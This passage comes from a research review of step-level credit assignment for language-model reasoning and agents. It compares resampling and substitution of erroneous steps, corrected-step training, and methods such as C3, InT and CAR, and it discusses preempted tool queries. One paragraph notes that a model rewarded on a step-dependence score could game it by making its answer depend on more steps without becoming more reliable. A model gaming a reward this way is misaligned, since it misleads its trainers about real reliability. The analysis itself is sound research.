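The error deserves no blame by the resampling measure, because removing it raised the success rate by only 0.0013 percentage points. The model would have gone wrong there or soon afterwards anyway. Substitution gives a different result because it compares the error with a step the model would almost never have produced.

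The improvement does not prove that the replaced step caused the failure, because the replacement draws on a correct solution and may help simply by passing on information from it. When Yang and colleagues wrote replacements without the solution, the success rate was only 0.17 per cent. On an even harder set of problems, they gave the model the opening of the correct solution as a hint and let it continue from just before the error. It succeeded 2.4 per cent of the time, compared with 3.1 per cent after a corrected step.

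Zhang's ALFWorld study separates these two explanations more directly. For each of 30 failed runs, it selected the turn where the model was least confident, used one set of reruns to find the best alternative action at that turn, and tested that action in a second set. The alternative succeeded 8.5 percentage points more often than the original action. But its success rate was only 3.3 points higher than that of the best alternative at a randomly chosen turn, with an uncertainty interval of −2.1 to 13.3 points. Finding an alternative action that makes a run succeed is therefore weak evidence that the original action caused the failure.

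Yang and colleagues then trained the model to imitate each attempt up to the error, followed by its own corrected step. After that, they trained it on outcome rewards as usual. On 40 problems from IMO-AnswerBench, an olympiad-level test, its score rose from 11.7 to 25.6 per cent, compared with 23.5 per cent when it was trained on outcome rewards alone. Across all four of their test sets, adding the corrections raised scores by an average of 3 points over outcome rewards alone.

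### Training, diagnosis and the preempted query

| Method | Change to the run | Use in training |
|---|---|---|
| C3, by Chen and colleagues | Resamples a message | The credit serves as the advantage |
| InT, by Yang and colleagues | Substitutes a corrected step | The model imitates the correction |
| Decorative-step score, by Zhao and colleagues | Changes the numbers in a step | The model imitates solutions without low-scoring steps |
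| CAR, by Shah | Resamples a step | None |
| Sentence importance, by Bogdan and colleagues and Macar and colleagues | Resamples a sentence | None |

Zhang also ran a short training pilot to test whether credit that takes account of the outcome helps a model learn. The pilot was inconclusive because the version that was ahead after three updates was 1.6 points behind after six.

None of the methods in the table adds its credit to the reward, so none creates an incentive to drop backups or split steps. Zhao and colleagues suggest using their score as a reward in future. A model trained that way could earn more reward by making its answer depend on more of its steps, even if this did not make the answer more reliable.

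None of these studies reports a test that distinguishes preempted steps from redundant ones. In the two-query run, with the same probabilities as before, resampling gives the same advantages, 0.25 for B and 0 for A. Shah's point-of-commitment rule, applied to the success, would therefore pick B, even though the agent discarded B's result. CAR's Shapley values would be 0.125 for each query, because holding either one in place makes success certain. As with the earlier credit rules, all these numbers would stay the same if the agent read both results.

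Macar and colleagues keep restatements out, but that does not solve this problem either. If the two queries count as different ideas, the archive still supplies the answer when A is missing, so A appears to have had no effect. If they count as the same idea, removing B also removes A, so B appears as important as A, which supplied the answer.

We would learn more from changing a query's reply than from removing the query, and CAR already has an operation that replaces a tool's reply. If the index's reply is replaced with a different but plausible answer, an agent that uses only the first result will give that answer, while the same change to the archive's reply will have no effect. If the agent reads both results, either change makes the sources disagree, so both changes should sometimes affect the answer. Zhao and colleagues change numbers in a similar way, but their score combines two tests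 and ignores the direction of the effect. With a language model, the result would still need careful interpretation, because a false reply can introduce a contradiction absent from the original run, and the model may respond by checking a source it would otherwise have ignored.
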